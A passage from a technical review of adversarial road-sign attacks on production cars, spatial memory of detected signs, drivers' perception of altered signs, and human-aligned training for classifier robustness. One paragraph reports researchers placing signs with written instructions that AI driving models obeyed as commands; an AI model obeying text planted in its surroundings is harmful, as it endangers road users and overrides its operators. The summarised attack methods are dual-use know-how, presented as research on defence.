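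Wang's team used hiding attacks, which aim to stop a car from detecting a real sign. It chose three published methods that had been reported to work on models they were not designed for. These were the 2018 extension of the stop-sign sticker attack to detectors, a 2019 method by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, and a 2022 method by Jia, Lu and colleagues. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the researchers who wrote them. Wang's team had no access to the cars' software, so it computed each attack on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Three methods, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations.

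They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver would need it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time. The table shows how many combinations succeeded:

| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2 to 4 |
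|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Jia, Lu and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The method with the best published record never worked, although the paper that introduced it had reported success against a car of an unnamed model. The two attacks that did work made car 2 miss the stop sign on all three runs, so the average over four cars understates how vulnerable that car is.

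The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the original papers mostly counted individual frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign. Three runs are also very few, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row about once in 20 attempts. It is very unlikely that most of the 28 failures came from attacks with success rates that high, but some of those attacks might work occasionally. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is too high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they did not test.

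In its announcement, UC Irvine (2025) also claimed more than the car tests had found. It said that altered signs could trick systems into "seeing nonexistent roadside commands" as well as missing real ones. On the cars, the team had tried only attacks meant to hide signs, and none of them hid a speed limit sign.

### Spatial memory

One possible reason for the low success rate is that most of the cars keep signs in memory. To test this, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, and waited 20 to 60 seconds before driving past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. The stop symbol stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, and the speed limit appeared as the car went by. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, so these cars evidently store a sign's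 type and location until they have passed it, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

Memory changes what an attack has to achieve. Call the shortest time in which a car can detect and store a sign one "look". If an attack succeeds on each look with probability p, and the m looks are independent, then:

chance of hiding a real sign = p^m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)^m

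A hiding attack must succeed on every look, because a single correct detection puts the sign into memory. A false sign needs to succeed only once. The table gives some examples in per cent:

| Looks | Hiding a sign, p = 90% | False sign, p = 90% | False sign, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 81 | 99 | 19 |
| 5 | 59 | over 99.9 | 41 |
| 20 | 12 | over 99.9 | 88 |

With 20 looks, an attack that works on 90% of looks hides the sign on all 20 in only about 12% of drives (0.9^20). A false sign with the same success rate is almost certain to appear at least once, and one that works on only 10% of looks would still appear on 88% of drives.

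The number of looks depends on the distance d over which the car can read the sign, its speed v, and the time t that one look takes:

m = d / (v × t)

At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres to a sign in about 2.2 seconds. That allows about two looks if each takes a full second, or about 45 if a single frame from a camera running at 20 frames per second is enough. Wang and colleagues found that one second was enough but did not test anything shorter.

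The formula also suggests that testing at 5 mph made the cars seem less vulnerable to hiding attacks than they would be in traffic. Over the same distance, a car gets six times as many looks at a sign at 5 mph as at 30 mph. If each look lasts one second and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign on each look, it would work on 24% of drives at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph.

Real looks are not independent, since stickers that fool a detector once will probably fool it again a moment later in the same light. If the 90% attack worked on either every look or none, it would hide the sign on 90% of drives, however many looks there were. The true figure for 20 looks is probably between 12% and 90%. Even without independence, creating a false sign is never harder than hiding a real one if the chance of success on each look is the same, because a false sign has to fool the detector only once, while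 hiding a sign requires fooling it on every look.

Distance matters too, because a hiding attack can fail if it works poorly at even one range of distances. The 2018 method hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed for in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and in 56.8% of frames on average. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the estimated success rate fell to 6.6%. For the three methods on six detectors they were not designed for, allowing for memory lowered the average from 39.1% to 12.6%, close to the rate on the real cars. The researchers take this as evidence that memory is a major reason the attacks failed.

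The two cars that read stop signs don't fit that explanation well. Car 1, the only car without spatial memory, resisted all six attacks, while two attacks succeeded every time against Car 2, which had it. Car 2's detector must have missed the sign nearly every time, so there was nothing to store. Memory may have protected the speed limit functions, but the stop sign results seem to have depended on the quality of the detector.

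None of this covers the original stop-sign stickers, which made a classifier mistake one sign for another. In a car with memory, the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If so, the car would display the speed limit it read last. Otherwise, it would display the one it read first, when the sign was still far away and small. Wang and colleagues left this question for later work.

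*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) is an early report of a production car misreading altered signs. Engineers at the car-electronics company Harman altered speed limit signs using only shades of grey, so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage. They expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool a system they could not inspect, but report that the signs consistently misled a real car in drive-by tests. At the time, most commercial systems could read only speed limits.

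### How memory differs from a driver's use of context

Drivers also remember signs. Someone who has read a stop sign will still stop if a parked van later hides it. A car's spatial memory holds only signs that the car has already detected, so it cannot help with a sign the car fails to detect every time. But a driver who never saw the sign may still slow down after noticing the line painted across the road, the crossing traffic and the layout of the junction.

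The difference between cars and drivers is larger with false signs. The car's memory keeps a mistaken detection just as it keeps a correct one, and a single mistaken detection can put a sign on the display. A driver who glimpses something odd can look again and consider whether such a sign belongs there. The experiments with line drawings showed that people spot misplaced objects at a glance, although expectations also make experienced drivers overlook signs on the unusual side of the road.

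A map could give a car some of the same context. The cars on the roof had no map to help them, because no map shows temporary signs in a car park. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign reading, and found no mention of any source other than the camera for 12 of them.

Reading every sign correctly is not always enough, because drivers sometimes have to disobey a legible sign, for example when a police officer is directing traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled its cars in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.

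### False signs on two production cars

Ma and colleagues, whose feature-removal study appears above, also tested their posters on two production cars. The posters imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and, for one of the cars, a "children crossing" sign. The researchers placed them straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement. A person in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97% of runs. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so one success could not carry over into the next.

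A car's memory of detected signs should produce a contrast between hidden and false signs, but it may not be the main cause of the contrast here. In outdoor tests in sunshine, the speed limit poster had already fooled the detector it was designed for in 97.7% of frames, and a second detector in 84%. A car without memory would probably have displayed the sign on most drives too. The two studies, which shared two members of Wang's team, also used different attack methods and may have tested different cars.

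A car's memory matters more for the weaker posters. At its night-time rate of 47.8%, the false stop sign would have a 96% chance of being detected at least once in five independent looks. Ma and colleagues argue that such a poster could always succeed against a car with memory, but they did not test this on a car, and one of their two cars could not read stop signs at all.

A trial counted as a success if a symbol appeared on a screen. The cars did not have to brake, and the emergency stops the team reports happened in a driving simulator. The simulated car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the posters from earlier methods. According to the team, the car detected the older posters only at short range, too late for them to affect its decision. The road trials did not include the older posters or a simple picture of a red ring for comparison, so it is hard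 to tell how much of the 97% is due to the method and how much is due to cars accepting almost any round sign with a digit on it.

On most roads, context should rule out a 5 km/h limit. A person who thought they saw one on a main road would probably assume they had misread it.

### Newer tests and the record on real roads

No further test of altered signs on production cars seems to have appeared in 2026, but researchers have tested parts of driving systems. MohajerAnsari and colleagues stuck two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, on a real Speed Limit 35 sign and photographed it from four distances, all under five metres. Four networks with ordinary training classified it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The networks classified each photograph separately, whereas a car's camera would have been recording the sign since it was much farther away.

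Errors in one component do not always affect the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks could make more than 70% of objects go undetected and still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

Driving systems built on AI models that can read have a different weakness. *Manipulated Road Signs*, from heise online, reports that researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University put up signs with written instructions, which the models treated as commands. The attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time in simulations and with model vehicles, although the rate varied greatly between AI models. Human drivers also depend heavily on words, but they know that they don't have to obey a sign put up by a stranger.

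There seems to be no documented crash or traffic violation caused by a deliberately altered sign. Some may have happened without being recorded, since a driver may correct the error without reporting it, and investigators may never examine the sign. Automated cars also disobey signs that nobody is known to have altered. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the US road safety regulator is examining whether a 2025 software recall fixed this problem in Waymo's cars. A car can disobey a sign it has recognised, for instance by misjudging whether the rule applies.

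### What drivers believe the car can read

In most cars with sign reading, the driver is the last safeguard. At Level 2 of the standard scale of driving automation, the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car alerts them to take over. A car that has missed a stop sign does not detect its error and gives no alert, so the driver must anticipate or notice the error unaided.

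Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, asked whether people expect such errors. They showed university students an ordinary stop sign and one covered with a computed multicoloured pattern, made with the method behind the 2017 stickers. The students rated two statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree): that the image showed a stop sign, and that current AI technology would classify it as one. The average ratings from the 205 people in the analysis were:

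| | Ordinary sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| "I think this image shows a stop sign" | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| "Current AI technology will classify it as one" | 4.50 | 4.15 |

People saw that the pattern might cause problems for a machine but still expected the machine to handle it. Those who had more trust in AI for driving gave the machine higher ratings for the altered sign. People who said they understood AI well did not give it significantly lower ratings, so general knowledge of AI seems to help little in predicting this failure.

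*Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study, used more signs but fewer people. The researchers started with two pictures of each of 11 types of American sign. They used four versions of each picture, for a total of 88 images: the original, one with a faint digital perturbation, one with a visible sticker-type perturbation, and one with its pixels scrambled. Participants rated every image twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once for themselves and once for AI. The researchers recruited 230 people online and excluded 64, including 34 they suspected of using software to fill in the survey.

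The remaining 166 people rated themselves and AI out of 7. The two ratings together averaged 6.16 for original signs, 6.16 for signs with the faint perturbation, 6.15 for signs with the visible one and 2.54 for scrambled images. Over all the images, people rated themselves at 5.33 and AI at 5.18. The gap between the two ratings did not vary significantly with the type of image (p = 0.341). If the gap was the same for every type, AI's average rating for signs with either perturbation was about 6.1.

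This differs from the 2022 result, in which people rated the machine lower for the altered sign. The studies' designs may explain the difference. The students in 2022 judged one pair of pictures, which made the alteration hard to miss. In the later study, people worked through two blocks of 88 similar questions, and the session took 55 minutes on average. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may have affected the answers.

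Both studies conclude that people overestimate AI, but neither tested a classifier or a car on its pictures. The researchers assumed that the machine would fail on every attacked image because earlier work had reported 0% accuracy. For the stickers, that figure came from small research networks. On the production cars, 28 of 30 attacks had no effect, so a driver who expects a car to read an altered stop sign may be right about most cars. The faint perturbations support the conclusion even less, because a camera on a road may not detect them. People do seem overconfident about the worst cases, such as car 2, and they cannot tell which case applies to their own car.

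The ratings also don't measure how accurately people read signs, because the statement on the screen always named the correct sign and participants only had to agree or disagree, with no time limit. Still, the students' ratings of 4.96 and 4.92 are among the few pieces of direct evidence that sticker-type patterns hardly affect people. The drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

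### Whether drivers notice the failure

People may watch a car misread an altered sign without noticing the error. *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023) reports an online survey of 100 American car owners. In still pictures, participants could tell an altered stop sign from a clean one, and they gave AI a lower rating for the altered one. They then imagined that they were supervising an automated car and watched a simulated drive of about 11 seconds. In the version shown to 57 of them, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it.

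When the researchers asked what had happened, 54 of the 57 said that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign. Only three mentioned that someone had tampered with the sign. Thirteen said that the AI had not stopped or that a person had intervened. An answer could fall into more than one category, and at least ten of these thirteen were also among the 54, perhaps because they thought a person had stopped the car. When asked what information would have helped them avoid the violation, 25 gave answers suggesting that they did not see why anyone needed to take over.

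The other 43 participants saw a car swerve into a truck after driving over a printed patch on the road. Most noticed that something had gone wrong, and 28 blamed the AI. Several thought the patch was ice. A crash is hard to overlook, but rolling past a stop sign may have looked normal because many human drivers do it. Zhang and colleagues add that the sign's size and angle in the video may have made the alteration hard to see. A driver in a real car would have a better view and more reason to pay attention, but might be less alert after supervising for an hour without incident.

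Of those who saw the stop-sign video, 20 wanted the car to point out the stop sign and 19 wanted some kind of alert. A car cannot warn about a sign it has failed to detect, but if its display normally shows stop signs, an attentive driver who sees a stop sign and no symbol can tell that the car has probably missed it. The displays that Wang and colleagues tested allow this check for stop signs because they show the symbol before the car reaches the sign. They show a speed limit only as the car passes the sign, so the driver cannot notice a missing or wrong limit until the sign is behind them.

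## Whether training on human feature importance makes classifiers more robust

Drivers may not notice when a car misreads a sign, so it would help if classifiers made fewer mistakes. One proposal is human-aligned training, which rewards a model for relying on the features that people rely on. Stickers and shadows seldom stop people from reading a sign, so a classifier that used the same features might cope with them too. Researchers have tried this mostly with photographs of everyday objects. Networks can learn to match people's importance maps fairly closely, but there is not much evidence that the match itself makes them harder to fool.

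The results depend heavily on the test, because a network can pass easier tests and fail harder ones. Random corruptions, such as blur and noise, are not chosen to cause any particular error. Natural shift means testing on a different kind of picture, such as sketches instead of photographs. A transferred attack uses a perturbation computed on another model, while a direct attack uses one computed on the tested model. In an adapted attack, the attacker also studies the defence and looks for a way around it.

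Adapted attacks matter especially here, because many attacks follow the input gradient and human-aligned training often changes that gradient. If the gradient vanishes, the attack may fail even though an effective perturbation exists. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found this with distillation, a defence that retrains a network on its own output probabilities. On handwritten digits, the distilled network's gradients were so close to zero that a simple attack left the pictures unchanged, so the network looked safe. Perturbations generated using other networks fooled it at least as easily as they fooled an undefended network.

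### The neural harmonizer

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with people before trying to change any of them. Their human feature importance maps came mainly from ClickMe, the successor to Clicktionary, which had maps for 196,499 photographs. In ClickMe, the player's partner, which has to recognise the object, is a network rather than another person. Players could learn what the network responds to, so the maps may slightly reflect that as well as what matters to people.

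For each network, they drew an input-gradient map and measured how well its ranking of the pixels matched the human ranking. They divided this correlation by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players, so an alignment score of 100% would mean that a network matched people as well as people matched one another. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNext, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly but had an alignment score of 22%, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

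These scores look even worse against a simple control. The researchers averaged all the human maps into one, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture, and compared it with the individual maps. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the individual maps better than this average did.

The neural harmonizer adds a penalty for mismatched maps to ordinary training:

loss = λ₁ Σ_i ‖[z(P_i(g))]⁺ − [z(P_i(φ))]⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σ θ²

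In this formula, g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. P_i produces a blurred and shrunken copy of a map, and the blurring increases with i. The function z rescales each copy to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. The last term keeps the network's internal weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Photographs without a human map contribute to every term except the one that compares the two maps.

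Comparing the maps at several scales helps because gradient maps are speckled, whereas players uncover whole patches. A gradient map with specks in the right area may match the human map poorly in fine detail but quite well after both are blurred.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks on human feature importance. A vision transformer's alignment with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs improved by 4%. The trade-off between accuracy and alignment in existing networks is therefore avoidable. But the researchers scored alignment with the same kind of gradient map they had used in training, and maps made in other ways might give a different result.

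In a second experiment, which depended less on the maps, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a photograph showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized networks' accuracy rose in a more human-like way than that of comparable ordinary networks, although nobody had trained them to do this. So the harmonizer seems to change how networks use evidence as well as how their maps look. These experiments measured accuracy and alignment but not robustness.

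### Attacks on harmonized networks

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, attacked 283 networks, including 14 harmonized and 4 adversarially trained ones. They used a direct attack that takes three steps along the gradient, and searched for the smallest perturbation that made it succeed on each of 1,000 photographs. Every attack succeeded on every network, so harmonizing did not make networks immune, and the useful comparison is how large the perturbations had to be.

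The average size of the changes tolerated was 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. The harmonized network's average was 61% of the other's, but it was 14% more accurate on ordinary photographs. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonizing significantly improved tolerance overall.

A stronger penalty did not always align networks more closely with people. Across six harmonized versions of one convolutional network, alignment stayed between 71% and 75% as the penalty grew tenfold. In a hybrid transformer, alignment rose from 45% to 59%, while accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.1%.

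The attacks on harmonized networks also changed different parts of the picture, distorting a monkey's face, for example, but not the background. Linsley and colleagues argue that such attacks are less dangerous because they would affect people too. But this pattern partly follows from the method, because the attack uses the gradient, and training had made the gradient resemble the human map. Nobody showed the attacked pictures to people, who may find a faint change to a monkey's face just as hard to see as a faint change to the leaves behind it.

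The attack was also fairly weak, with only three steps and no adaptation to the harmonizer. A more thorough search might find smaller perturbations, and the harmonized networks might lose more of their apparent tolerance than the others. The researchers compared their attack with a slower, stronger one on 100 networks, and the two sets of tolerance scores had a correlation of 0.71. That supports the broad ranking but does little to establish the exact size of the benefit from harmonizing.

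Across the whole collection, more accurate networks tended to tolerate larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70), but the attacks on them matched human maps less well (−0.53). The most accurate network was about as tolerant as the adversarially trained ones, but the attacks on it tended to avoid the parts of the image that people find important.

Better training data and larger models have not made classifiers as robust as people, though. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, among networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, even the best struggle with images that people handle effortlessly.

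### The position and the size of the gradient

A small calculation shows why matching people's maps might not help much. Suppose a classifier's score for "stop" leads the next class by m, and let g be the gradient of that lead. A small change δ can reduce the lead by at most ‖g‖ × ‖δ‖, where the bars denote length, so the smallest change that removes the lead is about:

smallest change = m / ‖g‖

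The table uses invented numbers for a stop sign with two features, the word and the rim, and a lead of 10. Its last three columns give the smallest change that removes the lead.

| Network | Gradient at word | Gradient at rim | Word and rim | Word only | Rim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Importance moved to the word | 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | impossible |
| Whole gradient halved | 1.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

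Moving all the importance to the word protects the network against changes at the rim, such as the ring-shaped patches described earlier, but makes it easier to fool with changes to the word. It does nothing against changes spread over the whole sign. Halving the gradient helps against all three kinds of change.

The harmonizer rescales both maps before comparing them, so its penalty controls where the gradient is large but not its overall size. The improvement in tolerance that Linsley and colleagues report must have come from another effect of the training, or from the attack working less well on those networks. Stickers are large changes and real networks are not linear, so the calculation is only a rough guide to what would happen on a road.

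There is also direct evidence that ordinary networks depend partly on the features people use. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations for each photograph on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network, and averaged the 2,700 results. Much of the speckle cancelled out, leaving recognisable shapes such as the outline of a shark. Shown only one of these averaged perturbations, people picked the right object from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases.

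The researchers then split the perturbations into the part on the object and the part on the background, and tested each as a transferred attack on four other networks. The background part lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to between 61% and 69%, and the object part to between 32% and 37%. A network can evidently rely on the object, as it should, and still be far too sensitive to faint changes in it.

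### Penalties on gradients

The harmonizer rewards a network for using what people use. An older method instead penalises it for using what people consider irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added this term to the loss:

penalty = λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d [A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd (Σ_k log p_nk)]²

A_nd is 1 if a person has marked input value d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The network gives class k the probability p_nk. The term grows when small changes to the marked values would affect the network's output. The researchers chose to shrink irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

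"Right for the Right Reasons" tested a training penalty for relying on chosen parts of an image, using handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. A network trained without the penalty got only 55% of the test pictures right, compared with 96% for the same design on normal digits. When the penalty covered the squares, accuracy returned to the normal level.

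This is good causal evidence, since the network's design and training pictures stayed the same and only the penalty changed. In a simpler task that two rules could solve equally well, marking 50 pictures (0.2% of the set) was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training step included some of them. But the digit test changed a misleading clue and did not include random corruption or attacks.

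Copying people was not essential either. In another version, which used no human marking, Ross and colleagues trained a second network with a penalty for relying on whatever the first had relied on most. On the digits, a single round of this restored normal accuracy. The improvement came from no longer relying on the misleading clue, which can be identified without human knowledge.

The method would be harder to apply to a stop sign. An engineer could mark the background as irrelevant, but could not use a map of positions to exclude a fragile pattern of fine edges along the rim without also excluding the octagon's outline, which is in the same place. The harmonizer's maps have the same limitation.

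Ross and Doshi-Velez dropped the human marks and penalised the gradient everywhere:

loss = H(y, p) + λ‖∇ₓH(y, p)‖²

H is the classification loss for the correct label y and the network's output p, and ∇ₓH is its gradient with respect to the image. This corresponds roughly to the last row of the invented example. On handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters, the penalised networks resisted transferred attacks well, but they still seemed vulnerable to direct attacks. They generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the perturbations were larger than those used in adversarial training. On house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training worked best against direct attacks and most transferred ones. The attacks were standard and were not adapted to the penalty.

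The penalty also seemed to make the networks' mistakes more understandable. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at digits that an attack had altered until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. For handwritten digits, people thought that answer the most plausible in 16.4% of cases when the attack targeted a penalised network and 2.0% when it targeted an ordinary one. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was small, and the differences in how often people found the networks' mistakes unreasonable were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The training used no information about how people read digits, so any resemblance to people was a side effect.

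*Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses importance maps to guide training on small photographs of objects. It reports substantially better adversarial robustness with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

### Training for shape

Changing a network's training pictures can also change what it relies on. In 2018, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues trained networks on photographs with altered textures, and the networks relied more on shape and coped better with random distortions. The greater reliance on shape might explain the improvement, but altering the textures also made the training pictures more varied, which can by itself help a network cope with distortion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to add variety without favouring shape, or the reverse. Disagreement over how to measure shape bias makes such a comparison harder to interpret.

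Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a more general relationship across 118 networks. They scored the networks on 106 benchmarks, some of which compare them with brain recordings or human behaviour, and then attacked each network directly with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One of the four does not need gradients, so a network is less likely to look robust merely because its gradients are uninformative. However, the attacks were not adapted to particular defences.

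Similarity to people or animals predicted robustness only weakly. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% for the smallest perturbations, and the relationship was not significant for larger ones. Many of the individual behaviour benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the larger sizes. Even the largest perturbations changed colours by at most one level on the 255-level scale.

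Shape was an exception, because scores on benchmarks that pit shape against texture were among the strongest predictors of robustness. The paper's conclusion describes these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture, but a network scores higher on them by choosing the shape. This does not establish that relying on shape makes a network robust, since adversarial training could increase both. Hoak and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Subramanian and colleagues, in which the range of fine and coarse detail that a network uses accounted for both its shape bias and its robustness.

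Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks with a first stage modelled on the brain's visual cortex, because AutoAttack did not run properly on them. They suspect that gradient problems had made these networks look more robust in earlier tests than they were.

### Robustness as a cause of alignment

Robust training can make a network's gradients look more meaningful to people, even if it uses no human data. Menn and colleagues credit this finding to several teams, including Tsipras and colleagues (2019). A short approximation suggests why it happens. Adversarial training lowers the loss J at the worst permitted change, and for small changes of size up to ε:

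maximum of J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ε‖∇ₓJ(x)‖

Adversarial training therefore includes something close to the gradient penalty. A feature is worth using only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the sensitivity it adds. Large, high-contrast features such as printed letters tend to meet this condition, and fragile ones tend not to, so the remaining gradient follows things that people can see. This fits the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, in which perturbations from adversarially trained networks made people name the wrong animal.

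But people do not always use the features they can see. Of the 84 networks that Fel and colleagues compared with people, 13 had been trained to resist noise or attacks, and none of those 13 scored above 38% on alignment. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that adversarial training made gradients only slightly clearer, much less than their own penalty did, though they used a simple one-step version of that training.

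Robustness can evidently come from processing that looks nothing like human attention. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examines transformers trained on images with text and then fine-tuned to resist attacks. Units called attention heads control which parts of an image exchange information. The researchers estimated how much each head in the first layer contributed to accuracy on attacked pictures, and found that the most helpful heads concentrated on "meaningless pure white regions".

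### Changing attention without changing robustness

The most direct test of the opposite direction is to make a network's attention more like a person's and see whether the network becomes more robust. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, did this with a vision transformer, using records of where people looked in photographs of everyday scenes. Knights changed only the network's attention weights and trained a control network on the same records paired with the wrong photographs.

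Training brought the network's feature-importance maps closer to people's than they had been before, and closer than the control's. Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, on randomly corrupted ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs unlike those used in training. For the corrupted photographs, the results were 243 times more likely if the training had made no difference than if it had made one. Knights presents this as good news because the alignment didn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't improve robustness either.

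The change in attention was small, however. People's attention is more concentrated than the network's, and the training closed only about a tenth of that gap. A larger change might have had more effect. The study did not include attacks, and where people look is not quite the same as what they need in order to recognise something. A similar procedure on a ResNet-50 lowered both its match with people and its accuracy, which fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

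*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) separated attention from robustness more thoroughly, although the attention came from another network, not from people. Small transformers learned to copy a teacher network's attention while developing their own features. On average, their attention ended up 97 times closer to the teacher's than the attention of networks that started with all the teacher's weights and then trained further.

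Yet they lost more accuracy under natural shift, including on sketches and difficult photographs. In two of three repeats, longer training almost closed this gap while attention stayed the same. When Ponnock then forced attention to change, so that different parts of an image drew less on the same few places, robustness did not detectably change. Ponnock concludes that attention maps show "where a model looks, not what it knows". The experiment was small, with 100 classes and no attacks, but it gives a strong reason not to judge a network's robustness by its attention maps.

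*Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Its redesigned transformer, which has sharper attention, did better on random corruptions, artistic versions of objects, and objects against misleading backgrounds. However, the redesign may also have changed the features the network learned, so the improvement may not come from the better attention maps themselves.

### Similarity judgements and brain recordings

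The best recent evidence for human-aligned training comes from judgements about which of three images is the odd one out, rather than from importance maps. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) fitted a teacher network to a set of these human judgements, used it to label many more sets of three, and trained other networks to match those labels. One transformer's agreement with people on broad distinctions, such as animals versus tools, rose from 36.1% to 65.7%.

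The trained networks also did better under natural shift. They improved when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same category, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that networks often misclassify. Those photographs are natural pictures chosen for their difficulty, without computed perturbations, although they are sometimes called adversarial. The reported robustness tests did not include computed attacks.

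It is unclear how much this would help with signs. Learning that a lizard is more like a dog than a plant may help a network recognise an unfamiliar animal. But 30 and 80 speed limit signs are already very similar, and the network has to tell them apart by one digit.

Work with brain recordings raises the question of whether the biological information matters. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) trained a small network to classify pictures while matching recordings from three visual areas of macaque brains. When they used all three areas, accuracy improved on four, two or none of the 19 kinds of random corruption they tested, depending on how they measured the match.

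Jain and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which random numbers with similar statistics helped about as much as real recordings from the first visual area. The extra task in those studies probably helped by making training harder, and the information from the brain was not needed. In their own experiments, scrambling the recordings made a large difference with one measure of the match, a small difference with a second and none with the third.

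The harmonizer needs a similar check. Linsley and colleagues compared harmonized networks with networks trained without human maps, but not with networks trained on the wrong maps. A map that highlights the centre matches human maps better than half of the ordinary networks do, so training on it might produce some of the same benefits. A fuller experiment would train identical networks on the correct human maps, on shuffled maps, on one average map and on no maps. It would then attack all four with methods adapted to the training and with patches placed on and off the features that people use. If only the correct maps helped, that would be good evidence that human feature importance itself makes networks more robust.

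## Building shape, rules and language into sign classifiers

Training a network to match people's importance maps is an indirect way to make it read signs as people do. Road signs already follow published rules that give outline, colour, words and symbols fixed meanings. Engineers have tried to build this structure into classifiers by training them on plain shapes, adding separate checks that follow the rules, and using written descriptions of signs during training. If such a classifier copes better with stickers or shadows, the reason may be human-like features, but it could also be extra training data or the use of several models that do not all fail together.

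### Training on plain shapes

In *Adversary ML Resilience in Autonomous Driving through Human Centered Perception Mechanisms*, Shah (2023) tested whether a network trained only on shapes could recognise signs. In a ten-week summer project, Shah trained a small convolutional network on pictures of octagons, circles, squares and triangles from a set of 520, then tested it on pictures from a set of 877 photographs of Russian signs and traffic lights. An octagon stood for a stop sign, a circle for a speed limit and a triangle for a pedestrian crossing, which left the square for traffic lights. The paper calls this transfer learning, which usually means training on one task and then continuing to train on another. But it describes no training on signs, so the network apparently went straight from shapes to the test.

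Shah compared six combinations of training and test pictures. In the altered sets, half the pictures had tape, graffiti or a lighting change added digitally. The results combine speed, accuracy and "generalizability" in equal parts into a score with a maximum of 1:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | Clean signs | 0.92 |
| Clean shapes | Clean signs | 0.68 |
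| Altered signs | Altered signs | 0.65 |
| Altered shapes | Altered signs | 0.41 |
| Clean signs | Altered signs | 0.37 |
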